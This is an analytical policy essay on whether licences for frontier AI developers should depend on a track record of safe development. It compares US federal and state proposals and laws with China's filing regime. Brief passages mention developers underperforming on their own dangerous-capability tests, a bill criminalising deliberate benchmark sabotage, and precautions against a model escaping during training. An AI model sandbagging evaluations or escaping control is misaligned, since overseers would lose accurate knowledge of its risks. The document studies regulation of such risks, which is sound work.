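# Licensing frontier AI developers: should a record of safe development be required for entry?

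## What a licence for AI developers would be, and how past conduct could count

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that is illegal without it. Airlines, banks, drug makers and operators of nuclear power plants need licences because one careless firm in those industries can hurt many people before any court hears the case. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

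Whoever drafts such a licence has to decide what an applicant must show. It could be a plan, a set of test results, or a track record, meaning the documented past conduct and results of a company or of the people who run it. A rule that makes a licence depend wholly or partly on a track record is a past-conduct test. Whether AI should have one depends on how well past practice predicts future safety, and on who gains. The test may keep out newcomers (firms with no track record of their own in the activity), and incumbents (the firms already operating when the rule takes effect) may find ways to use it against their rivals.

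### Licensing and the milder alternatives

Governments have several other tools that people often loosely call "licensing". Registration requires a company to tell an authority who it is and what it is doing, and the authority adds it to a list but cannot turn it away. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report certain facts, such as test results or accidents. Liability lets people harmed by a product sue for damages. A regulator can also write standards, check for breaches and fine offenders. Under all of these a company may start work without permission, whereas under licensing it needs permission before it begins and can lose it later.

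Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early treatment of these options for AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They began with voluntary certification, which they thought would probably not suffice, then considered enforcement by a supervisory authority and finally licensing. Enforcement after the fact can shut people out of a market even if it requires no licence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of publicly traded companies. A government can therefore exclude known offenders without licensing, but licensing also lets it examine every applicant beforehand, including those not yet caught doing anything wrong.

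That extra scrutiny has drawbacks, and Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved it for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. The argument for accepting the drawbacks rests on the severity of the possible harms. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) attributes support for licensing to a worry that some harms could be too grave to leave to a system, such as liability, that acts only after they have happened.

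### Judging the company or judging the model

An authority grants a developer licence after judging the company itself. Model approval is permission to train or release one particular model, granted after the authority has judged that model. Anderljung and colleagues note only briefly, in a footnote, that one could license either the activity or the entity, but the choice matters a great deal for past conduct. Under pure model approval, the maker's history need not matter at all, because the decision can rest on the model's test results alone.

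*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the most developed argument for regulating companies rather than models. It starts from the difficulty of defining which models a law covers. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the arithmetic used to train a model. That same month OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to new training methods and to computing for longer when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold. Defining covered models by their dangerous properties instead would discourage developers from looking for those properties, since finding them might bring the developer under the law.

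Their other argument bears more directly on track records. Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any model. A company may guard an important algorithm badly, fail to vet a new employee who turns out to be a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that approving a drug as a product makes sense because its maker's later actions do not usually make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. Governments supervise banks because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. If that is right, and safety depends largely on how a firm runs itself, then the firm's history contains evidence that no test of a finished model can supply. That is a big assumption, and Ball and Ramakrishnan took no position on how strict the rules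 should be. The options they listed range from disclosure duties to the site licences and continuous inspection used for nuclear plants.

Rules that apply to companies must define which companies they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would exclude most start-ups, but the planned-spending clause would cover a heavily funded newcomer in its first year, before it had any record to show. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the worry that firms would split their spending among subsidiaries by saying that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements. They admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous capabilities spreading to firms well behind the frontier.

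The stage at which a licence is required matters as much as what it covers. A licence to release a model resembles drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues argued that it might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release, companies use models internally first, and some models may never go on general sale. They therefore also considered a licence to train, with conditions such as security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Smith would also license the hardware. In his illustration, Microsoft holds a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI obtains one licence to train a model there and another to release it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require anyone training a model above 10^25 operations to first present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures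 for shutting a system down. Developers could lose their licence for breaking listed prohibitions.

When an authority decides whether to grant a licence to train a model, the model does not yet exist. The authority can examine the company's plans, premises, staff and past conduct. Past conduct would therefore carry most weight in licences to train. When deciding on a licence to release, the authority can at least test the model.

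### Where the proposal came from

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for licensing when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Asked for specific reforms, he first proposed an agency that would license all work beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could later withdraw a licence, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He also wanted safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. The threshold for a licence could be an amount of computing power or, better in his view, a capability such as helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He said he had future systems in mind, not the models available then.

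Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's. This would be a form of model approval. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted the need for a new agency and preferred rules on how people use AI. Senator Lindsey Graham explained how a licence might affect conduct. He compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may simply decide to build a plant, and suggested that the possibility of going out of business would give a company a reason to do things right. Altman agreed, but none of his three recommendations made an applicant's history a condition of a first licence. Conduct would count only afterwards, as a ground for withdrawing the licence.

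In September 2023 the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, set out the idea in a one-page framework. Under the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To qualify, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions concern a company's current practices, but the body could also audit companies seeking licences and would keep a public database showing when significant incidents occurred. The framework would therefore have built up track records, but it set no rules for how to use them.

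The two senators and Altman have since shifted their positions. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a bill the senators introduced in September 2025 would bar a model from commercial deployment until it met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme. Approval would therefore depend on the model rather than the company. When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this tone with that of his earlier testimony.

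### Five ways to use a track record

A past-conduct test can take several forms, which treat newcomers very differently. In the mildest, the authority refuses applicants with serious past violations and ignores the rest of their history, so a newcomer passes easily. An experience requirement makes applicants show that they have already done similar work safely, which a firm with no record cannot do, however good its plans are.

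A middle option is to score the record, so that it earns points alongside such things as security, staffing and risk plans. Two laws that list the same factors could still differ considerably in how hard they make entry, depending on how the authority treats a newcomer's missing record. Suppose the record is worth 20 points out of 100 and the pass mark is 70. If the authority gives the newcomer zero for the record, the newcomer needs 70 of the remaining 80 points, or 87.5 per cent. If the authority leaves the record out and scales the other scores up to 100, the newcomer needs only 56 of the 80 points, or 70 per cent.

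A good record can also earn a firm a lighter review. Every applicant must meet the same requirements, but firms with good records get a quicker decision or fewer checks. Newcomers can still enter, but more slowly, which may be a real handicap in a field where models become outdated within months. Last, an authority can make good conduct a condition of renewal, so that a firm's record affects whether it keeps its licence but not whether it first gets one. This is the form closest to what Altman and Graham discussed. It lets firms enter without a record, but relies entirely on the authority's willingness to act later against a firm that by then has customers and employees.

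In each form, the record may belong to the company or to its people. A new firm has some history if its engineers and managers ran safe projects elsewhere, and an old firm may keep its good name after the people who earned it have left. US law already has rules that depend on an individual's record or background. People can be barred from serving as company directors, and Anderljung and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires people who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins to undergo a security risk assessment. Rules on people also make it harder to escape a bad record by closing one company and founding another.

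### The case for a past-conduct test, and the objections

The qualities that matter most in a developer, technical skill and a culture in which people report problems, are hard for an outsider to inspect. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly. It also argues that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. A track record gives such a regulator something to judge, and it is hard to fake. Any company can write an impressive safety framework (a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them) in a few weeks, but following one for years means delaying some releases and losing some sales. The risk of losing a licence also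 gives a company an incentive to be careful, as Graham points out. If cutting a corner would save an amount *c* and carries a probability *p* of losing a licence worth *V*, the company has a financial reason not to do it when *pV* is greater than *c*. *V* is enormous for a firm whose whole business needs the licence, but *p* may be low, because an authority may hesitate to close a developer whose systems hundreds of millions of people use. If the company expects that hesitation, the threat of losing the licence has little deterrent effect.

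It is less certain whether a record predicts anything. Disasters are rare, so most developers will have a clean record whether or not they are careful. Suppose a company has released twenty models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent chance of one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that chance could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Releases also differ, because each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, and Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A defender of the test would answer that an authority should look at small failures and near misses, known as precursor events, and at how the company handled them. This is better evidence, but it exists only if somebody has kept honest records, and a rule that simply counted incidents would punish the companies that reported most.

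If only experienced firms may train frontier models, and firms can gain that experience only by training them, no new firm can qualify once the law takes effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of firms at the American frontier in 2025 at five to ten. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies and support so that licensing would not overburden new entrants. These would help a small firm pay for compliance but would not give it a record of safe development. A provisional licence with tight limits could let a newcomer start small and build up a record. For AI, this would require work on a scale small enough to be safe but similar enough to frontier development for the authority to learn something from it, and it is not obvious that such a scale exists.

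Finally, a past-conduct test invites regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered, by design or in practice, to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Incumbents own the only records and know best how to describe them, so they are likely to have a large say in what counts as a good one. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulators who know less than the industry are easier to capture, and that even expert regulation can increase the power of incumbents. Their suggested precautions include independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the firms they oversaw. Officials might also mistake a cooperative manner for a safe record. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that after the 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day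 compared to other CEOs", in his actions as well as his words. A loosely worded test might let a good impression from one morning pass for a track record.

### What three American states have done instead

While federal officials experimented in 2026 with controls on individual model releases, three states chose to require disclosure. California was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The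 law combines a test of the model with a test of the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had described as a possible intermediate step.

A large developer in California must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. It must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Frontier developers of every size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers don't need the state's approval to train or release a model. From 2027 a state department will review the definitions each year. The legislature noted in the act that smaller companies might also pose catastrophic risks one day.

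New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and a later one up to $3 million. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so losing a licence would be a far greater threat than the fine.

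The New York act has a registration requirement that resembles a licence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material facts change. To meet this condition, a developer only has to file the statement, which covers such matters as who owns the company and whom to contact, and pay a share of the administrative costs. A developer with a very poor safety record can do this as easily as any other. New York had opened the register by November 2026, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026).

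Illinois went further on checking with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026, as the Washington Examiner's "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" reported. The bill became law in July and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

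A past-conduct test would need an audit trail of that kind, as well as California's incident reports. For now, outsiders cannot use the Californian reports to compare developers. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the annual reports that the Office of Emergency Services must send to the legislature and the governor from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The office and the state's attorney general may pass the individual reports to the federal government, but no federal body licenses AI developers and could use the reports for that purpose.

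## A 2024 model bill that would have scored applicants on reputation

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a draft law that would have created such a body. The group announced it as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risks. The draft was a model bill, which an outside group writes for legislators to borrow from, so it never had legal force. It included a test of past conduct, since an applicant's reputation would have counted towards the score that decided whether it got a permit.

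### Four tiers and four permits

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. The bill would have set up a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. To guard against regulatory capture, senior officials could not own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving to and from the industry, but also thought these limits might be too harsh.

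The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's later law, would start in the low tier, where developers had no duties. Larger systems would start in the medium tier unless they met the criteria for a higher one. Developers of medium-concern systems would have to register a training plan and test the system every month. If it scored 80 per cent on any listed benchmark, they would have to stop training and report it. Systems at or very near the frontier, or with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, would be high-concern and need a permit. The agency would have had 12 months to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern", and until 30 months after the bill's passage to set the conditions for deployment.

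A developer in the high tier would have needed four kinds of permit. The hardware permit covered one collection of machines, and the training permit covered one system. A third permit covered possession of one set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The deployment permit covered one final version of the model for a stated group of users. A substantial change to any of these required a new application, so a developer might have had to apply several times for one product. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

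Three of the four were model approvals, but the scoring rules brought the company's own qualities into every one of them.

### How the scoring would have worked

Section 8(e) required the agency to write rules for scoring each application and to decide what an applicant needed to pass. The bill listed factors to consider but did not assign them weights. For a training permit, the agency would look at how well the applicant had specified the model's maximum intended capabilities and explained why these would be safe. It would also look at the computing budget, the precautions against the model escaping during training, and the plan for halting training if the model developed unexpectedly.

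Section 8(f) added factors that applied to all four permits. Some concerned plans for matters such as liability insurance and detecting and reporting incidents. Others concerned the applicant, including its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out the plans it had filed. A good track record would therefore have earned an applicant points.

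Forecasting ability is much easier to check than reputation. An official can compare what a company predicted before training with what the finished model could do. The bill might even have helped newcomers build a record of forecasts, because it required medium-tier developers to state benchmark scores when they registered a training plan. Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for scores before training had started. If the scores were predictions, though, a small firm could have collected several years of them without a permit. Its success with smaller models would still be imperfect evidence about larger ones. Reputation has no comparable measure, and the bill did not specify whose opinion should count.

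A panel of three randomly chosen officials, called "AI Judges", would have decided each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel was supposed to finish within 60 days, though the bill allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to do so. The panel could have granted or refused a permit, attached conditions or asked for revisions.

An invented example shows how much the reputation factor could matter. An established laboratory and a newcomer apply for training permits and file identical safety plans. The newcomer has money and capable staff, some of whom made good forecasts at earlier employers, but the firm itself has never trained a frontier model. The weights and scores below, and the pass mark of 75, are illustrative.

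| Item | Points available | Established laboratory | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan for the training run | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Insurance and incident reporting | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Resources, abilities, reputation and willingness | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 72 |

The laboratory gets a permit and the newcomer does not, although their plans are identical. The laboratory could have passed with a considerably worse plan, because it has 32 points from the other items and needs only 43 of the 60 points for safety planning. The newcomer needs 51. If the panel counted only forecasts that a firm had made about its own models, the newcomer would lose another 8 points and need 59 of the 60.

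Small differences between panels would matter too. A panel that gave the newcomer 7 points for reputation instead of 4 would have let it through. If the agency left out reputation for firms with no record, much as US government buyers give such bidders a neutral rating, the newcomer would have 68 points out of 85, or 80 per cent, the same as the laboratory.

If the laboratory has kept to its earlier plans, its new one deserves more trust. But a reputation also reflects fame, good relations with officials and the size of a communications department, and the bill gave the panel no way to separate these from reliability. The newcomer has a low score because the panel lacks information about it, not because it has broken promises. That is a good reason to supervise it more closely but a weaker reason to refuse its application.

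### Discretion, and the cost of doing without it

Mowshowitz objected that under this provision a company could follow every rule and still have no right to a permit, because officials could refuse any applicant that made them uneasy or had annoyed them. He thought they might refuse Elon Musk, or shut out newcomers in general. These are separate dangers. A neutral rating for firms without a record would not help Musk, whose companies have plenty of history and money. He would need protection against officials who marked his companies down because they disliked him.

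He also disliked the use of points and would have preferred a well-defined set of safety and security requirements. Under the bill as drafted, a developer would have to assemble expensive resources and aim for as high a score as possible, without knowing whether it would be enough. An incumbent can bear that uncertainty more easily than a newcomer, whose investors must put up the money before they know whether the firm will be allowed to train anything.

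Yet Mowshowitz did not think that fixed rules would solve the problem. Some laboratories may look for ways around the rules, or seem incapable of acting wisely. If the authority cannot consider such conduct, its rules must be much stricter for everyone, because they have to be safe even when the worst applicant follows them only to the letter. Suppose one company in five would exploit any gap in its reporting duties. An authority that can consider conduct could put inspectors in that company alone, rather than having to put them in all five or accept the gap.

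That is a good argument for considering how applicants behave, but it doesn't require a score for reputation. A narrower provision could have counted only proven conduct, such as a false statement in an application or a breach of a permit condition. The bill already made knowing violations of both kinds felonies, so the agency would have had findings to use. The narrower provision would miss a company that stays just within the letter of every rule, which is the case that worried Mowshowitz. But it would leave much less room for favouritism, and a newcomer would start with a clean record instead of a low score.

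Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, was more favourable but agreed that it depended heavily on senior officials embracing its purpose. Robins doubted that anyone could design a framework flexible enough for such large unknowns without giving officials powers they might abuse. The appeals process offered some protection, since a company could take a refusal to a standing appeals board, which could consider the application afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this gave companies too many attempts, because the error he most wanted to avoid was approving a dangerous model. However, an appeal might be the only chance for a newcomer with a low reputation score to have somebody else review its application.

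### The free-speech objection

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government bar on speech before it takes place, rather than a penalty afterwards. Mowshowitz dismissed the remark as the sort of thing Cato says about most regulation. The legal question is still serious, and a reputation score makes it harder for the government to win.

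The first question is whether an AI model is speech at all. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines this in some detail. Mark and Scher both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and they favour government powers to restrict dangerous models. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in which an academic challenged a rule that required a licence for his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. The Ninth Circuit appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine and is not ordinarily read by people. Its decision is not binding, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the matter.

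Mark and Scher compare model weights with object code, because nobody uses billions of learned numbers to express an idea to someone else. They think the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably does not cover weights, but probably covers training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, and text that people use a model to produce. Critics of regulation reply that a language model's whole function is expression, so nobody can separate the machine from the speech. On Mark and Scher's analysis, the hardware permit would be the easiest of the four to defend, since hardware falls outside the First Amendment. The deployment permit would be harder to defend, because it controls whether the public may use a tool for writing.

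Even if some of this is speech, courts would not automatically strike down the bill. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which forbids publication outright, from an "administrative" one. Courts presume classic restraints are unconstitutional and allow them only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher consider an approval system for AI models administrative and expect courts to uphold it, because its procedures protect developers who think officials have treated them unfairly.

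Scoring applicants on reputation is a problem because of the standards that courts apply to such licences. *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969) concerned an Alabama city's rule that let officials refuse parade permits on grounds as broad as public welfare, decency or morals, which the city had used against civil-rights marchers. The Supreme Court held that a licence for activity protected by the First Amendment needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), it struck down a mayor's open-ended power over permits for newspaper vending boxes, and allowed the newspaper to challenge the rule without first applying for a permit. When the standards are vague, a court can't easily tell whether an official refused someone because of their views, and applicants may keep quiet to stay in favour.

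"Reputation" and "willingness" are broad and subjective criteria. An AI company that had criticised the president could never be sure why it had received 4 points instead of 12. A test of whether a model gives useful help in making a biological weapon is far easier to defend, because the company can repeat the test and dispute the result.

The bill's supporters could have argued that weights are not speech, so these precedents would not apply to a permit to hold them. They could also have pointed to the 60-day target and the appeals. Most usefully, the agency could have defined reputation narrowly in its scoring rules before anyone applied, for instance as the number of proven violations in the last five years. In *Lakewood*, the Supreme Court accepted that a binding administrative interpretation can supply limits missing from a law's text.

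Other parts of the bill weakened these replies. It required courts to interpret the agency's powers broadly. The drafters had reason to include this, because the Supreme Court has struck down rules on major issues where Congress had not clearly granted the power to make them. Mark and Scher also think that a licensing agency would need explicit authority from Congress. But Congress can grant authority clearly and still limit the grounds for refusal. The bill also allowed courts to set aside a rule that made a scoring criterion stricter only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A newcomer that thought the agency had rewritten the reputation criterion to exclude it would have had difficulty winning in court.

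Whether model weights are speech was still unsettled in late 2026. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. For a past-conduct test, such protections would favour listed violations and written reasons over a general impression of the applicant.

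### Judging the test results instead

Eight months after the Center's bill, Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced a much narrower one. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S. 5616, lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It covered models that were available to US users and trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. It addressed only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

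A new office in the Department of Commerce would have designed a standard test of whether a model increased these risks, compared with what a person could do without access to such a model. Developers would run the test themselves before deployment and submit the results, which the office would assess against standardised rubrics. The office would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. The under secretary in charge could then prohibit deployment if the safeguards were insufficient, but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review, which would get priority, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a separate 90-day limit for each.

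The bill also stated that new requirements should "not bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". This was a "sense of Congress" provision, an expression of opinion that a rejected company could not enforce. The test procedure would have done more for newcomers. If the two firms in the invented example had trained equally safe models and submitted the same results, the office would have had no reason under the rubrics to treat them differently. Reviewers would also have had to check that the developer was complying with the act's other requirements, but these did not include a history of safe development.

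Officials would still have had some discretion, because the under secretary "may" begin a review but would not have had to. An office that trusted an incumbent could have let its model through unreviewed while examining the newcomer's for up to 90 days. Since developers ran the tests, the results would also have depended on their skill and honesty. A company that made little effort to draw out its model's dangerous abilities would have looked safer than one that tried hard. The Center's drafters anticipated this danger and made it a crime to deliberately sabotage a benchmark score. S. 5616 would have let the office request any additional materials it needed, but the office would still have needed some idea of whom to doubt. A history of accurate test reports would have been relevant evidence, even where the decision itself rested on the model.

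The Senate bill also left reviews until the deployment stage. It defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the office would not have reviewed a model that a company used only internally.

### The Center's second draft

The Center revised its bill in April 2025. The new version, the Responsible AI Act, would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and those who built narrow systems with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Any other developer would need independent auditors to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate before it could get a deployment permit. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) described the bill as ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025 but close to the minimum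 needed for safety.

Neither of these accounts of the new bill mentions scoring applicants on reputation. Reputation could still matter, because an agency with the power to require extra safeguards could demand more from firms it trusted less. But a newcomer without a track record could show the agency a good audit instead. An audit can cover security, staffing and internal procedures, which a test of the model cannot. The main risk of capture would then be that auditors go easy on developers they depend on for business.

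A federal bill of July 2026 would deal with that risk by licensing the auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Department of Commerce would license and oversee independent verification organisations, and each "very large" developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment. The verifier could access unredacted records at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

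Developers would choose their own verifier, according to Policy Gradients, an AI policy publication. The duty would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the preceding three years, so almost all newcomers would be exempt. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training but had not yet sold much would also be exempt, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, based on spending alone, would have covered it.

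## China's registration of generative AI services

Since August 2023, a Chinese regulator has had to clear an AI service before the public may use it, a requirement the American bills only proposed. The procedure is called *beian*, which means filing or putting on record. It goes well beyond the filing that New York requires and is a form of model approval, because officials test the service and can keep it off the market. It covers far more products than the US release controls of 2026, and hundreds of new firms have gone through it, so it can help test the claim that requiring prior permission shuts newcomers out.

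### What the rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, introduced filing in 2022, first for recommendation algorithms. The regulator published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other central regulators on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

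The draft would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, a standard that the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes as effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars argued for softer wording in articles and at roundtables. Technology companies lobbied for it quietly, especially Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft. The final text, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires only "effective measures" to improve those qualities in training data. An incumbent therefore did influence the rule, but the lighter burden it sought also helped newcomers.

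The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so they don't need clearance under these measures to train a model or use it internally. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms. The regulations do not define those criteria. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and found that, in practice, the criteria cover every public-facing AI service.

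The written law is less strict than the practice. Article 17 refers to the 2022 rules, which give a provider ten working days *after* starting a service to file, according to the text quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. But officials require providers to complete the filing before launch. Pi and colleagues point out that the face-to-face part of the review of large models has no explicit legal basis, and ChinaTalk repeatedly heard that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing". A large company whose staff deal with the regulator every week can probably cope with this more easily than a start-up making its first application.

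### What an applicant submits, and who decides

China has two tracks, filing and registration. A company that has trained its own model, or adapted someone else's, must file it. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration passes the application to the national office, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms. A company whose product merely calls a model that has completed filing registers the product with the local office. Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand. A newcomer can therefore build a business on an approved model quite easily, but doing so would give the authorities little evidence of whether it could safely develop its own.

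For a full filing, a company must identify itself and the employee responsible for the algorithm, sign a letter of commitment, and show that its websites or apps have the ordinary operating licence or record. It must also describe its data sources, model design and measures against risk, and assess its own security using an official template. A large-model developer must also submit its user agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials then test the model and discuss it with the company, often over several rounds.

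A national standard has guided these assessments since 1 November 2025. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), sets requirements for training data, the model and security measures, and includes a reference method for assessing them. It is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly, according to the translator's note in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, though they worked from published documents and could not observe what reviewers do.

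The review of a newly developed model usually takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025. The developer must finish the model before submitting it, so the wait comes on top of development time.

A company that skips the process may be unable to launch its service, or may be fined and forced to take it down. In extreme cases, the people responsible may face criminal charges. App stores also help enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked permits required by earlier rules (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Enforcement has since grown. In the first phase of a national campaign in 2026, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the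 law firm Merits & Tree's bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026). That figure includes breaches other than missing filings.

### Whether past conduct counts

None of the documents that Pi and colleagues list covers an applicant's earlier accidents, violations or broken promises. Two items come close. A company already in trouble over its websites would presumably have a problem with the operating licence or record. Guangzhou's list of papers for an algorithm filing also includes a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, but the statement concerns present arrangements, so a new firm can write one.

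Officials may still consider an applicant's history. Much of the review consists of unpublished conversations with local officials, who may well go easier on a company they know, though there is no public evidence either way. If they do, China has an informal test of past conduct that no applicant can read or challenge, which would be worse for newcomers than a written one.

A provider's conduct matters after launch. Providers must correct and report illegal content, and must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. This resembles the arrangement that Altman and Graham discussed in 2023. However, the sanction applies to the service, and the measures do not bar the same company from registering another.

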